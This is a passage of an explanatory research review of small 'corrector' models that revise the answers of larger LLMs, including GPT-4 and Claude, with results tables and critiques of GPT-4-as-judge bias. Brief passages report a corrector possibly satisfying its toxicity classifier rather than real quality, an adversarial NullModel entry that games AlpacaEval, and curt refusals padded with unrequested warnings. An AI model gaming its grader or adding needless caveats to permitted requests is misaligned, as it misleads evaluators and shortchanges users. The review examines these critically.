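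Llama is a source model for code, but the code results are mixed. The high score on Mistral's programs probably reflects the kind of failures Mistral produced more than it reflects transfer. Mistral failed 495 of the 500 problems in the MBPP test set, and many of its programs may have failed over something trivial, such as formatting. Llama, with no training as a corrector, repaired 34.8% of the failed programs when prompted to criticise and revise them.

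The trained corrector's fix rate on GSM8K fell from 42.0% on Mistral's drafts to 28.8% on Qwen's, probably because the remaining problems were harder. Qwen solves most of GSM8K, and the 66 problems it missed are likely to be hard for any model. Correctors that had never trained on drafts also did worse on Qwen's. The fix rate of the original LLaDA, with the same guidance but no fine-tuning, fell from 30.4% to 16.7%, and Llama's fell from 29.5% to 22.7%.

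The corrector fixed maths solutions that Qwen couldn't. When Qwen criticised and revised its own wrong solutions, it fixed 12.1% on GSM8K and 0.6% on MATH. But on code, Qwen fixed 29.4% of its own failed programs, more than three times the share the corrector fixed.

### Repairing a draft or starting again

A fix rate on wrong drafts also doesn't show whether the corrector repaired the draft or solved the problem from scratch. In their main results, Oh and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned LLaDA with guidance from the problem alone, which gives N, the score without drafts. On the GSM8K problems that Llama got wrong, N was 43.9% and the full method scored 44.9%, so the model could have made nearly all of those "corrections" without reading the draft.

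The drafts were more useful on MATH, where they raised the score from 17.4% to 22.3%. Across the six benchmarks in the main results, the average rose from 22.4% to 24.8%. The drafts from Mistral and Qwen have no such comparison, so they may have added nothing.

A draft can raise or lower the corrector's accuracy. When Oh and colleagues replaced each draft with one written for a different problem, accuracy fell to 38.0% on GSM8K and 10.3% on MATH, both lower than the model's scores with no draft.

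The swap test includes no correct drafts, but an experiment with Llama has some. Llama answered each question five times, and the corrector revised an answer only if fewer than three of the five agreed. This filter doesn't require the correct answers. Compared with taking Llama's most common answer, this method raised accuracy on the whole test set from 86.80% to 86.96% on GSM8K and from 41.19% to 43.20% on MATH.

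Within the uncertain group, the corrector broke about half of the drafts that were already correct. On GSM8K it fixed 23 of 73 wrong drafts and broke 21 of 45 correct ones (47%). On MATH it fixed 46 of 254 wrong drafts and broke 36 of 65 correct ones (55%). It fixed more drafts than it broke only because wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones.

The corrector would probably break correct drafts much less often when Llama was sure of them, but behind Qwen its break rate would have to be very low to produce a net gain. Qwen got 66 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong, and the corrector fixed 19 of them. If it revised all of Qwen's answers, breaking 19 of the 1,253 correct ones, or 1.5%, would cancel that gain.

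### Grammar correction with three sizes of PaLM

For grammar correction, Vernikos and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter corrector on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and had it rewrite every draft. At test time, they gave it drafts from the 8-billion and 540-billion versions without retraining it. One corrector read a single draft and another read five: the model's most likely answer and four random samples. The score is F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall and so penalizes unnecessary edits.

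| | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B (source model) | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 48.62 | 59.92 | 65.37 |
| Corrected from one draft | 61.40 | 62.48 | 63.55 |
| Corrected from five drafts | 61.89 | 62.47 | 65.16 |

The corrector moves the scores of all three models towards a similar level, raising a weak model's score a lot and lowering a strong one's. Draft scores differ by 16.75 points between the smallest and largest PaLM, but the gap shrinks to 2.15 points after correction from one draft and 3.27 points after correction from five.

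The corrector's score on PaLM 8B's drafts is not far above what its base model can do alone. A T5 of the same size, fine-tuned to correct grammar without drafts, scored 59.38. Using that T5 instead of PaLM would have produced 10.76 points of the 13-point gain, so most of the gain has little to do with correcting PaLM's output. PaLM's drafts added the other 2.51 points, which is still notable because they were much worse than T5's own answers.

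With drafts from PaLM 540B, the corrector scored 5.78 points higher than T5 alone but slightly lower than the drafts themselves. Linear interpolation between the results for the two larger models puts the break-even score at about 63.1 with one draft and 65.0 with five. For PaLM 540B, the method requires generating five drafts and running a second model, and it lowers the score by 0.21 points.

Vernikos and colleagues didn't train a corrector on PaLM 540B's drafts, so we don't know how much of that loss is a mismatch penalty. A retrained corrector might have learned to make fewer changes to these better drafts. Still, a corrector this small may do little to improve the output of a model that already scores six points higher than the corrector's base model.

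A larger corrector performs better. When Vernikos and colleagues used a T5 with 11 billion parameters for grammar correction, it scored well above PaLM 62B, both as a corrector of PaLM's drafts and when fine-tuned without them. The benefit from the drafts shrank from about 3 points with the smaller corrector to half a point, because the large T5 was already better at the task than PaLM.

### One draft or several

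Using five drafts helped only after the upstream model was swapped. It added 0.49 points with PaLM 8B and 1.61 with PaLM 540B, but made no difference with the source model. Vernikos and colleagues suggest that a corrector trained on varied drafts is less likely to overfit to one model.

The extra information in five drafts could also explain these results, since a corrector can keep the edits that most of the drafts share. Overfitting fits the results better, because extra drafts should also have helped when correcting the source model's output, and in grammar correction they didn't. But three models and one task are weak evidence for overfitting. Having several drafts did help with the source model on restaurant descriptions, summaries and translation.

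In a milder test, Vernikos and colleagues changed the drafts but not the model. They gave PaLM 62B three different sets of example corrections in its prompt, and trained the corrector only on drafts from the first prompt. Correction raised PaLM's scores from 59.9, 58.9 and 56.2 to 62.5, 62.3 and 62.9, with the worst drafts reaching the highest final score. The corrector doesn't depend on one style of draft, at least from this model.

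### Restaurant descriptions and summaries

Switching from PaLM to Codex is a larger change because Codex comes from another company and was trained mainly on code. On the restaurant task, the swap lowered the corrected ROUGE-2 score by only 0.8 points, about the same as the difference between the two models' drafts.

The fine-tuned T5 did the task about as well without any drafts, so this strong result is only weak evidence of transfer. Vernikos and colleagues also trained a version that read only PaLM's drafts, without the restaurant data, and it scored 44.5, against 45.6 with both inputs. Each input contains nearly everything the corrector needs, so changing one of them can do little damage. A task in which the small model fails on its own would be a much stronger test of transfer.

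Vernikos and colleagues also placed a corrector behind Pegasus, a specialised summarisation model. They trained it on Pegasus's own drafts, so the experiment doesn't test a swap, but it does measure how much improvement was within reach. ROUGE-1 rose from 45.48 to 45.76, while ROUGE-2 fell from 23.88 to 23.78. Even with matching training drafts, there was practically nothing left to gain on these measures. The drafts were already good and resembled one another, so the corrector had little to combine.

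### Toxic language

Levelling is strongest in detoxification. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector based on GPT-2 Large to rewrite continuations of web text to be less offensive. The training drafts came from another copy of GPT-2 Large. The corrector then revised all the drafts from three other models, in up to three passes. The score is the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier labelled at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

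| Upstream model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (source model) | 52.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3 | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 27.5% | 2.3% |

There is no retrained corrector to compare with, but the mismatch penalty here can be at most 2.7 points for any of these models, because even a perfect corrector could only bring the share down to zero. In this respect, this test gives the clearest evidence of transfer among all the tasks.

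Reducing toxicity is also an easy task to transfer. Almost any prompt has a harmless continuation, and the corrector can produce one without capturing the meaning of the upstream model's draft. It could replace a fluent paragraph by GPT-3 with a duller one by GPT-2 and still get the best possible toxicity score. Welleck and colleagues found little change in fluency on the source model's drafts, but they report only toxicity for the larger models. The classifier that graded the outputs also supplied the training signal, so the corrector may have learned to satisfy the classifier in ways that a human reader wouldn't accept.

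### Choosing among answers

A small trained model can also improve a larger one by choosing among its answers. In *BBOX-ADAPTER*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 100 to 300 million parameters to score partial answers. The upstream model proposes several next sentences, the adapter keeps the three partial answers it scores highest, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The adapter isn't a corrector in the sense used here because it doesn't write any text, whereas Kim and colleagues' corrector writes new reasoning and can reach an answer that the upstream model never proposed.

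Sun and colleagues trained the adapter on outputs from GPT-3.5, then used it with davinci-002, an older OpenAI model without chat training, and with Mixtral-8×7B, an open model. The GPT-3.5 column below shows the best result among several ways of training the adapter. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

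| Task | GPT-3.5 (source model) | davinci-002 | Mixtral-8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 66.59 → 72.27 | 44.19 → 59.61 | 59.91 → 63.97 |
| GSM8K | 67.51 → 74.28 | 23.73 → 23.85 | 47.46 → 47.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 77.00 → 83.60 | 31.50 → 36.50 | 40.40 → 49.70 |

In mathematics, the adapter's benefit fell from 6.77 points to 0.12 and 0.15 after the swap, although both new models got more than half of the problems wrong and so had room to improve. A selector needs the upstream model to produce a right solution, which davinci-002 may seldom have done. But Mixtral solves almost half of these problems in one attempt, so several attempts should often include a right solution. It is more likely that the adapter had learned to recognise good reasoning as GPT-3.5 writes it.

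The gains on StrategyQA are larger but harder to interpret. Guessing yes or no should give about 50%, and davinci-002 started below that. Some of its 15-point gain may come from choosing answers that contain a clear yes or no.

For Mixtral on StrategyQA, Sun and colleagues also trained an adapter on Mixtral's own outputs, which scored 66.08 in the smaller size and 65.26 in the larger. The transferred adapter scored 2.11 points below the better of these, losing about a third of the reachable gain of 6.17 points. That is a larger share than Welleck and colleagues' corrector lost with GPT-3 Instruct upstream, so a corrector that chooses among outputs doesn't necessarily transfer better than one that rewrites them.

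A judge trained on answers from many models may transfer more easily. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict whether answers from many models are right. It predicted the correctness of other models' answers as well as its own, and outperformed models trained only to judge their own answers.

A judge of this kind could replace the oracle in the arithmetic tests by choosing which drafts to revise, and it wouldn't need to be very accurate. With GPT-3 Instruct on Multitask, a judge that flagged every wrong program could also flag up to 73% of the right ones before correction stopped improving accuracy. This again assumes that the corrector breaks 9.6% of the right programs it revises. The limit would be lower if the right programs the judge flagged were the ones the corrector was most likely to break.

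## Correcting closed API models such as GPT-4 and Claude

Users send prompts to a closed model through an API and receive answers from the provider's servers. The provider withholds the weights and usually the full list of next-token probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering often return only a summary of the reasoning. A corrector therefore has little to work with beyond the prompt and the finished answer.

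A corrector can work from the text a closed API returns, but some other ways of adapting a closed model also need its next-token probabilities. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) describes a method that multiplies these probabilities by those of a small model. The method can't run on an API that withholds them, and the paper urges providers to release them.

A corrector for mathematics may receive a wrong answer without the step that went wrong, whereas one that softens a rude answer or explains a curt refusal receives all the text it has to change. Hidden reasoning is therefore less of a handicap for helpfulness and safety, which are the focus of the main tests on closed models.

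### Aligner behind eleven upstream models

Ji and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 50,000 triples. The drafts in these triples came from several open models, and the corrections came from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. Each corrector then revised answers from eleven upstream models, including three closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

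The test prompts came from five datasets. One contains emotional conversations and another contains dialogues to summarise. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA supplied 700 harmful or sensitive questions each, and TruthfulQA supplied 817 questions that invite common falsehoods. GPT-4 compared each draft with its revision, and annotators checked the verdicts. The gain is

gain = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

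If the revised answers win 60% of the comparisons and lose 40%, the gain is 20%. The judging prompt told GPT-4 to avoid ties where it could. The 7-billion-parameter corrector, Aligner-7B, had these gains:

| Dataset and quality judged | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Mean of the eight open models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations, empathy | 27.7% | 25.6% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| Dialogue summaries, reasoning | 6.2% | 6.8% | 10.4% | 72.9% |
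| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 18.6% | 9.3% | 58.4% | 27.1% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 25.8% | 9.3% | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 16.3% | 8.4% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 28.0% | 7.0% | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| TruthfulQA, reliability | −1.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |

On the harmful questions, the closed models gained about as much on average as the open ones. They gained far less on summaries and practically nothing on TruthfulQA. With 700 questions and few ties, chance can move a gain by about 7 points in either direction, so GPT-3.5's gains on the harmful questions are only just distinguishable from zero.

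Many of the gains on GPT-4 seem to come from correcting its refusals. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4's short refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that Aligner-7B raised both scores by adding explanations. In one example, a user asks for legal brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, and GPT-4 replies, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The 13-billion-parameter corrector turns this into a paragraph that calls brothels illegal, suggests joining a community group, and warns against sex with minors, which the user hadn't mentioned. It is debatable whether the longer reply is more helpful.

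In one example, a user asks for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggests a veiled insult and adds a plea for kindness. Aligner-7B keeps the plea and removes the insult, so the answer is less harmful but no longer does what the user asked.

A small corrector was enough to make GPT-4's answers less harmful. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness gains were 28.6%, 25.8% and 25.1% with the 2B, 7B and 13B correctors. The helpfulness gains increased with corrector size, from 8.0% to 18.6% to 33.9%. Removing or explaining objectionable content in a GPT-4 answer is apparently easier than adding something useful to it.

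Anyone with API access can also ask the closed model to revise its own answer. Averaged over the two sets of harmful questions, having GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answers improved helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. Aligner-7B, a separate corrector, improved GPT-4's harmlessness more (26.9%) but its helpfulness less (17.5%).

The same correctors barely improved closed models' mathematics. Ji and colleagues report that on MATH, Aligner-7B improved GPT-4 by 0.11%, GPT-3.5 by 0.37% and Claude 2 by 0.28%, compared with 2.4% to 12.8% for the open models. The closed models had room to improve, since they still got many MATH problems wrong, but a corrector built on Llama 2 could rarely solve the problems that GPT-4 got wrong.

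### Familiar and unfamiliar models

Six of the eleven upstream models had supplied drafts for training: Alpaca-7B, the three sizes of Vicuna, and Llama2-Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The other five had not: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat. If correctors lose much when they meet unfamiliar drafts, the six familiar models should gain more. These are the mean gains of the familiar models, followed by those of the unfamiliar ones:

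| | Aligner-2B | Aligner-7B | Aligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 18.4% / 15.4% | 31.7% / 22.7% | 20.5% / 24.8% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 24.6% / 13.8% | 25.5% / 16.0% | 30.4% / 17.4% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 19.0% / 18.6% | 13.5% / 19.3% | 17.4% / 18.6% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 32.4% / 12.6% | 33.9% / 17.4% | 37.7% / 15.1% |

The familiar models gained more in harmlessness in every comparison, but they also had more room to improve, since Alpaca had no safety training and all five unfamiliar models did. Aligner-7B's largest harmlessness gains on BeaverTails were on Vicuna-33B (55.9%) and Alpaca (47.0%). Among models with safety training, the two familiar ones, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, gained less than the unfamiliar group on BeaverTails (an average of 8.9% against 16.0%) but more on HarmfulQA (25.4% against 17.4%).

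The familiar models led in three of the six helpfulness comparisons and trailed in the other three. But the unfamiliar group's average depends heavily on Claude 2. Without Claude 2, the familiar models lead in all six, and their lead with Aligner-7B on BeaverTails grows from 9 points to 18. The average can't measure a mismatch penalty because removing one model changes it this much.

Two sets of related models allow a more controlled comparison, though the room for improvement also differs within each set. Beaver-7B is a version of Alpaca with added safety training. Aligner-7B's harmlessness gain on BeaverTails was 47.0% for Alpaca and 12.0% for Beaver, presumably because Beaver wrote fewer harmful answers. In the Llama 2 family, the gains were 7.4% and 10.3% for the two familiar sizes and 2.4% for the unfamiliar 70B. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-70B's drafts were already safer on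 average than the corrections in the training data, so a corrector trained to imitate those corrections could do little to improve the drafts.

The unfamiliar models were not entirely new to the corrector. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the training corrections and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%, so the corrector had learned to write somewhat like both, even though it had never been trained to correct them. GPT-3.5 was also partly familiar, because Vicuna's developers trained Vicuna on conversations that users had shared, largely with ChatGPT. Claude 2 is the only model from a clearly separate line, and it gained more than the other closed models in every row of the Aligner-7B results. If Claude 2's unfamiliar drafts made the corrector less effective, the effect was small compared with whatever produced those gains.

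### The losses and the two averages

Only six of the 231 changes that Ji and colleagues report for these five datasets are negative. Three are for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the three correctors scored −0.5%, −1.2% and −0.2%. The largest of these is a net loss of only about ten answers, but it contradicts the paper's statement that Aligner-7B markedly improved GPT-4 in all five dimensions.

The other three losses are in helpfulness on HarmfulQA with Aligner-7B: −1.0% for Vicuna-33B, −5.7% for Llama2-7B and −6.6% for Llama2-70B. All three are small enough to be due to chance. Unfamiliarity with the models' drafts doesn't explain the losses well, since Vicuna-33B and Llama2-7B both supplied training drafts, and the 2B and 13B correctors made all three models more helpful on the same questions.

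The paper gives two averages for Aligner-7B's helpfulness gain, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. The higher figure matches the mean for emotional conversations and summaries (82.5% and 55.2%), and the lower one matches the mean helpfulness gain on the harmful questions (27.6% and 16.1%). The average harmlessness gain is 23.8% in the results, which agrees with the reported gains, but 22.8% in the abstract of Ji and colleagues' published version.

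The 68.9% figure is a poor estimate of the gain for closed models. Averaged over the same two datasets, the gain was about 84% for the open models and 28% for the closed ones. Without Claude 2's gain in empathy, the closed average would be even lower.

### MetaAligner and larger correctors

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later corrector that takes its goals as part of the input. Each goal is a quality described in words, such as harmlessness, honesty or humour, and the user can change the list from one answer to the next. Yang, Liu and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy answers unchanged, then used pairs of answers from existing preference datasets to train it to turn the worse answer into the better one. Versions with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters revised answers from ten upstream models, including the closed GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Sonnet.

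GPT-4 was again the judge, but this comparison was better suited to measuring transfer. GPT-4 compared the draft and the revised answer separately with the same reference answer from the dataset. The gain, T − A, is the increase in the share of wins over the reference, measured on the same scale for all the upstream models.

One of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, tests how well answers follow instructions and how honest, truthful and helpful they are. The average gains over these four qualities, in percentage points, were:

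| Upstream model | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11.9 | 38.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 9.4 | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 12.3 | 33.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 11.5 | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 13.1 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.0 | 36.6 | 40.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.8 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 8.2 | 32.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 |
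| Claude-3-Sonnet | 3.3 | 21.0 | 36.4 |

Yang and colleagues observe that larger upstream models within a family tend to gain less. This holds for most of the table, though not for Vicuna with the 13B corrector. The two closed models gained least from the two smaller correctors, but with the 13B corrector they gained almost as much as Llama2-70B and Gemma-7B.

The smallest corrector, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained three points on Claude's answers, while a larger one gained 36. Claude's answers therefore still had room for improvement, and the 1.1B corrector was probably limited by its own ability to improve answers better than those it could produce itself.

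Harmlessness scores, which Yang and colleagues measured on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, followed a similar pattern. The 1.1B corrector lowered Claude's score by 3.83 points, the only loss among the 300 changes they report for the three correctors. The 7B and 13B correctors raised Claude's score by 19.17 and 21.17 points. The 1.1B corrector raised Llama2-70B's score by 6.58 points, so an upstream model's size alone didn't make it hard to correct.

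The third dataset, IMHI, asks models to analyse mental health from social media posts. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a source model for this dataset because it wrote some of the training answers, while Claude wrote none. With the 13B corrector, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained an average of 28.7 points on IMHI and Claude gained 20.0, although their gains were within about a point of each other on the other datasets. Claude's smaller gain on IMHI could be a mismatch penalty, but the gap was only 2.4 points with the 7B corrector, and the 13B gap comes mostly from professionalism, one of the three qualities.

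No corrector in this work was trained on Claude's drafts, so R is missing. Yang and colleagues also report the closed models' gains but not their starting scores, so Claude's 36-point gain may be most of the possible improvement or only half of it.

### Correctors trained on synthetic drafts

A corrector can learn to improve other models' answers from entirely synthetic data. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, prompted the open model Falcon-40B to write questions, flawed answers and improved versions. They used this data to train separate correctors for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. They also trained a small classifier, called an inspector, for each of the three. The inspector scores an answer between 0 and 1, and the corrector revises the answer only if the score is below 0.5.

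The experiments included no closed models, but they did test the correctors on drafts from different open models. On the synthetic questions, the correctors, built on Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, beat Falcon-40B's drafts 79.2% of the time. They did slightly better on drafts from Llama-2-13B (84.0%) and Llama-2-70B (82.7%), so there was no sign of a penalty for changing the upstream model. All three upstream models were base models without chat training, so their drafts left a lot to improve. Falcon's ordinary drafts were also partly new to the correctors, which had trained on deliberately bad answers generated with Falcon.

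Ngweta and colleagues give a simple model of why correctors might transfer. They describe an answer by a vector, φ(x), which is the sum of content and style:

φ(x) = f(x) + Σ θₖTₖ(x)

Here f(x) is the content, which depends on the upstream model's knowledge. Each Tₖ(x) is a direction of style, such as politeness, and θₖ is how far the upstream model's output goes in that direction. A corrector for style k adds Tₖ(x) to its input. It doesn't have to learn f(x), which is much harder to learn, so under this formula the same corrector works whatever content the upstream model supplies.

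If this model is right, transfer should fail on false statements, because they are errors in f(x) and adding style doesn't repair them. The experiments fit this fairly well. Used alone on every draft, the Phi-2 corrector for factual accuracy won only 50% to 57% of comparisons with the three base models' drafts, while the one for helpfulness won 82% to 86%. Similarly, Aligner's gains on closed models are large for tone and safety but close to zero for facts and mathematics.

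Adding the same amount of politeness to every answer would also make already polite answers too polite. An inspector can prevent this by leaving good answers unchanged.

Ngweta and colleagues also compared their correctors with Aligner-7B on the same drafts. The Phi-2 correctors won 60% to 65% of comparisons on their own synthetic questions but only 35% to 39% on BeaverTails, whose questions resemble Aligner's training data. Each corrector did better on familiar kinds of question, whichever of the three models wrote the drafts. At least in this test, changing the questions affected the results more than changing the upstream model.

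### How far to trust a GPT-4 judge

The results for closed models depend heavily on GPT-4's judgments, which can be biased. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, which ranks models by such judgments, warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favour longer answers and models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs, and both warnings apply to Aligner.

Its corrections lengthened the answers of all three closed models. GPT-4's average answer grew from 80 to 128 units, GPT-3.5's from 68 to 92, and Claude 2's from 26 to 90. Ji and colleagues don't specify the unit, which is probably words or tokens. Claude 2's answers grew most and GPT-3.5's least, and the gains on the harmful questions follow the same order in all four rows of the Aligner-7B results.

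Ji and colleagues argue that length can't be decisive because corrected answers aren't always longer. This is a good argument for the open models, since correction shortened the answers of seven of the eight, but not for the closed models, whose answers got longer. The extra text may be useful, particularly when it replaces a one-line refusal, but it isn't possible to tell from GPT-4's verdicts whether it favored the corrected answers for their information or their length.

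Human judges agreed with GPT-4 in a double-blind check of the 2B corrector. For GPT-4's answers, they rated the helpfulness gain at 14.0% and the harmlessness gain at 25.4%, compared with 12.5% and 29.2% when GPT-4 was the judge. The gains on GPT-4 are therefore probably not due only to the automatic judge's biases, although people can favour longer answers too. The check didn't include Claude 2, whose answers increased most in length.

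In the Aligner experiment, GPT-4 also wrote many of the training corrections, supplied some of the test drafts and judged the results. If its judgements are biased towards text like its own, they favour the corrector when the draft came from Claude 2 or an open model. When GPT-4 wrote the draft, the bias could favour the draft instead, so it is less likely to explain the gains on GPT-4's drafts.

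MetaAligner has a similar problem on UltraFeedback. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, the dataset contains answers from 17 models, rated by GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore supplied the preferences used to train the corrector and also graded the results. With the 13B corrector, Claude's average gain was 36.4 points on this dataset, but 23.0 on HH-RLHF and 20.0 on IMHI, where other models and human experts supplied the preferences. The corrector may have partly learned GPT-4's preferences, or UltraFeedback answers may be easier to correct. With the 7B corrector, Claude gained slightly less on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF.

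Even with a perfect judge, relative win rates don't show how much better or worse a corrector makes each answer. Aligner's gain of 18.6% on GPT-4 means that, if there were no ties, the judge preferred GPT-4's draft about 41% of the time. Some of those cases were probably close calls, and in others the correction probably made the answer much worse, but the gain doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, a corrector that improves every answer scores 100% whether the improvements are slight or large.

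Comparisons between upstream models are the least reliable, because Aligner's baseline changes with each model. The 58.4% for Claude 2 and the 18.6% for GPT-4 are each relative to that model's own drafts. We can't tell from these figures which model gives the better final answers, or how much the mismatch penalty differs between them.

The score without drafts, N, is missing for the closed models too. Ji and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they compared Alpaca-7B's corrected answers with those of a copy of Alpaca-7B fine-tuned directly. The corrected answers won by a net 23.1% for helpfulness but only 0.4% for harmlessness. A small model trained to answer safely by itself was about as harmless as the corrected one, so some of the harmlessness gains on closed models may depend little on those models' drafts.

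### GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval

According to a community report that Ji and colleagues cite, adding Aligner-2B to GPT-4 Turbo raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, from 55.0% to 58.3%. GPT-4 Omni, a newer OpenAI model, scored 57.5%. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. The length-controlled version estimates what this win rate would be if the answers and the references were equally long.

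The figures without the corrector match a July 2024 leaderboard snapshot in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, which also distinguishes community submissions from results the maintainers have verified. The 3.3-point gain equals about 27 of the benchmark's 805 questions. That is more believable for a 2-billion-parameter model correcting GPT-4 Turbo's answers than the double-digit percentages elsewhere, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

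Adjusting for length still leaves the benchmark exposed to the judge's other weaknesses. Klu lists a length-controlled win rate of 86.46% for NullModel, an adversarial entry built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. Aligner wasn't designed to trick the judge, but it was trained on many GPT-4 answers, and a small bias toward such answers could produce a gain of three points.

### Newer closed models

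The closed models in these tests came out between late 2022 and spring 2024. No one appears to have published a swap test of a trained text corrector on a closed model from 2025 or 2026.

Recent work on correctors has concentrated on open models. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer sentence by sentence while the upstream model is still generating it. Its upstream models are Alpaca-7B and two sizes of Llama 3, and GPT-4 is the judge for most tasks. Using the method with a closed model would require an API that lets the user edit a partial answer and have the model continue from there, which not every provider offers. *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* presents a plug-in corrector for medical answers, meant to combine the strengths of open and closed models.

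*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate corrector is a second model that has to read the whole conversation again. The paper's correctors are small sets of extra weights inside the upstream model, so they can reuse the computation already done for the draft. Another set of weights chooses the right corrector for the type of harm. This design saves time but requires access to the upstream model's weights, so only the provider could use it with a closed model.

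Ji and colleagues have released their correctors, so anyone with API access could test one on a current closed model. The earlier gains poorly predict the result, because Aligner learned to imitate corrections by people, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B, and a newer model's drafts may already be better than those corrections. Aligner's gains on GPT-4 also depended partly on GPT-4's curt refusals, so it would have less to add to a model that explains its refusals.

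## Why gains shrink or turn negative on stronger models

When the upstream model is stronger, a corrector has fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct drafts that it could make wrong. The remaining errors may be harder to find and repair, and a small corrector may be unable to solve problems that the upstream model got right. Each of these lowers the gain, but the most important one varies between correctors.

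We can separate them by splitting the two rates in the earlier formula for the gain, (1 − a)f − ab. Suppose the corrector reworks a share u of the wrong drafts and gets a share s of those right. It also reworks a share v of the right drafts, and a share t of those are still right afterwards. Then f = us and b = v(1 − t), so

gain = (1 − a)us − av(1 − t)

A stronger upstream model raises a. If its errors are harder to detect, u falls, and if they are harder to repair, s falls. A corrector that rewrites needlessly has a high v. A corrector less able than the upstream model has a low t, because it often fails on problems that the upstream model solved.

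### From statistical to neural translation

Machine translation has the longest record of correctors applied to better and better drafts. In 2015 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began a regular contest in automatic post-editing, in which teams train correctors for machine translations. The organisers supplied sentences, their machine translations, and professional translators' corrections. Teams then used their correctors on new translations by the same system, so a low gain can't come from a mismatch between the upstream models used in training and testing.

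The main score is the translation edit rate (TER), the number of words one must insert, delete, replace or move, per 100 words, to turn a translation into the human correction. Lower scores are better. The figures below come from *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) and *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019).

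| Year | Languages | Upstream system | TER before correction | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | English to German | statistical | 24.76 | 3.24 |
| 2017 | English to German | statistical | 24.48 | 4.88 |
| 2017 | German to English | statistical | 15.55 | 0.26 |
| 2018 | English to German | statistical | 24.24 | 6.24 |
| 2018 | English to German | neural | 16.84 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | English to German | neural | 16.84 | 0.78 |
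| 2019 | English to Russian | neural | 16.16 | −0.43 |

In 2018 the teams corrected computing texts translated by statistical and neural systems. The neural translations needed about 30% less editing, but the best gain was 94% smaller. The best corrector for the statistical translations removed 26% of the necessary edits, while the best for the neural translations removed only 2%. Removing 26% from the neural translations would have produced a gain of 4.33 points, so having fewer errors to fix explains only about a third of the drop, and the lower repair rate explains the rest.

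The correctors improved a much smaller share of the neural translations than of the statistical ones, but they didn't do more damage. On the statistical translations, the best entry improved 1,111 of the 1,700 sentences that needed editing (65%) and made 331 of all 2,000 worse (17%). On the neural translations, the best entry improved 131 of the 766 sentences that needed editing (17%) and made 77 of all 1,023 worse (8%). It changed only about a quarter of the sentences, although three quarters needed editing.

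Gains may have shrunk partly because the remaining errors are harder to correct. Neural systems make fewer mistakes in word order, which leaves mostly errors in word choice, and Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that correctors handle these less reliably. But the teams also had only half as much human-corrected training data for the neural system, and good translations contain few errors to learn from. In 2019, better correctors doubled the best gain on the same neural translations, which recovered a little of the loss.

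Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2018), who won the 2018 statistical contest, doubted that their 0.34-point gain on the neural translations meant much. In *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task*, they suspected that most of it came from repairing nonsense words, which the neural system produced because of a flaw in how it handled pieces of words. Its builders could easily have fixed this flaw. They argued that no entry would have beaten the translation system if its builders had put as much effort into it as the teams had put into their correctors. They thought this might be the end of neural post-editing for strong neural systems built for a particular subject area.

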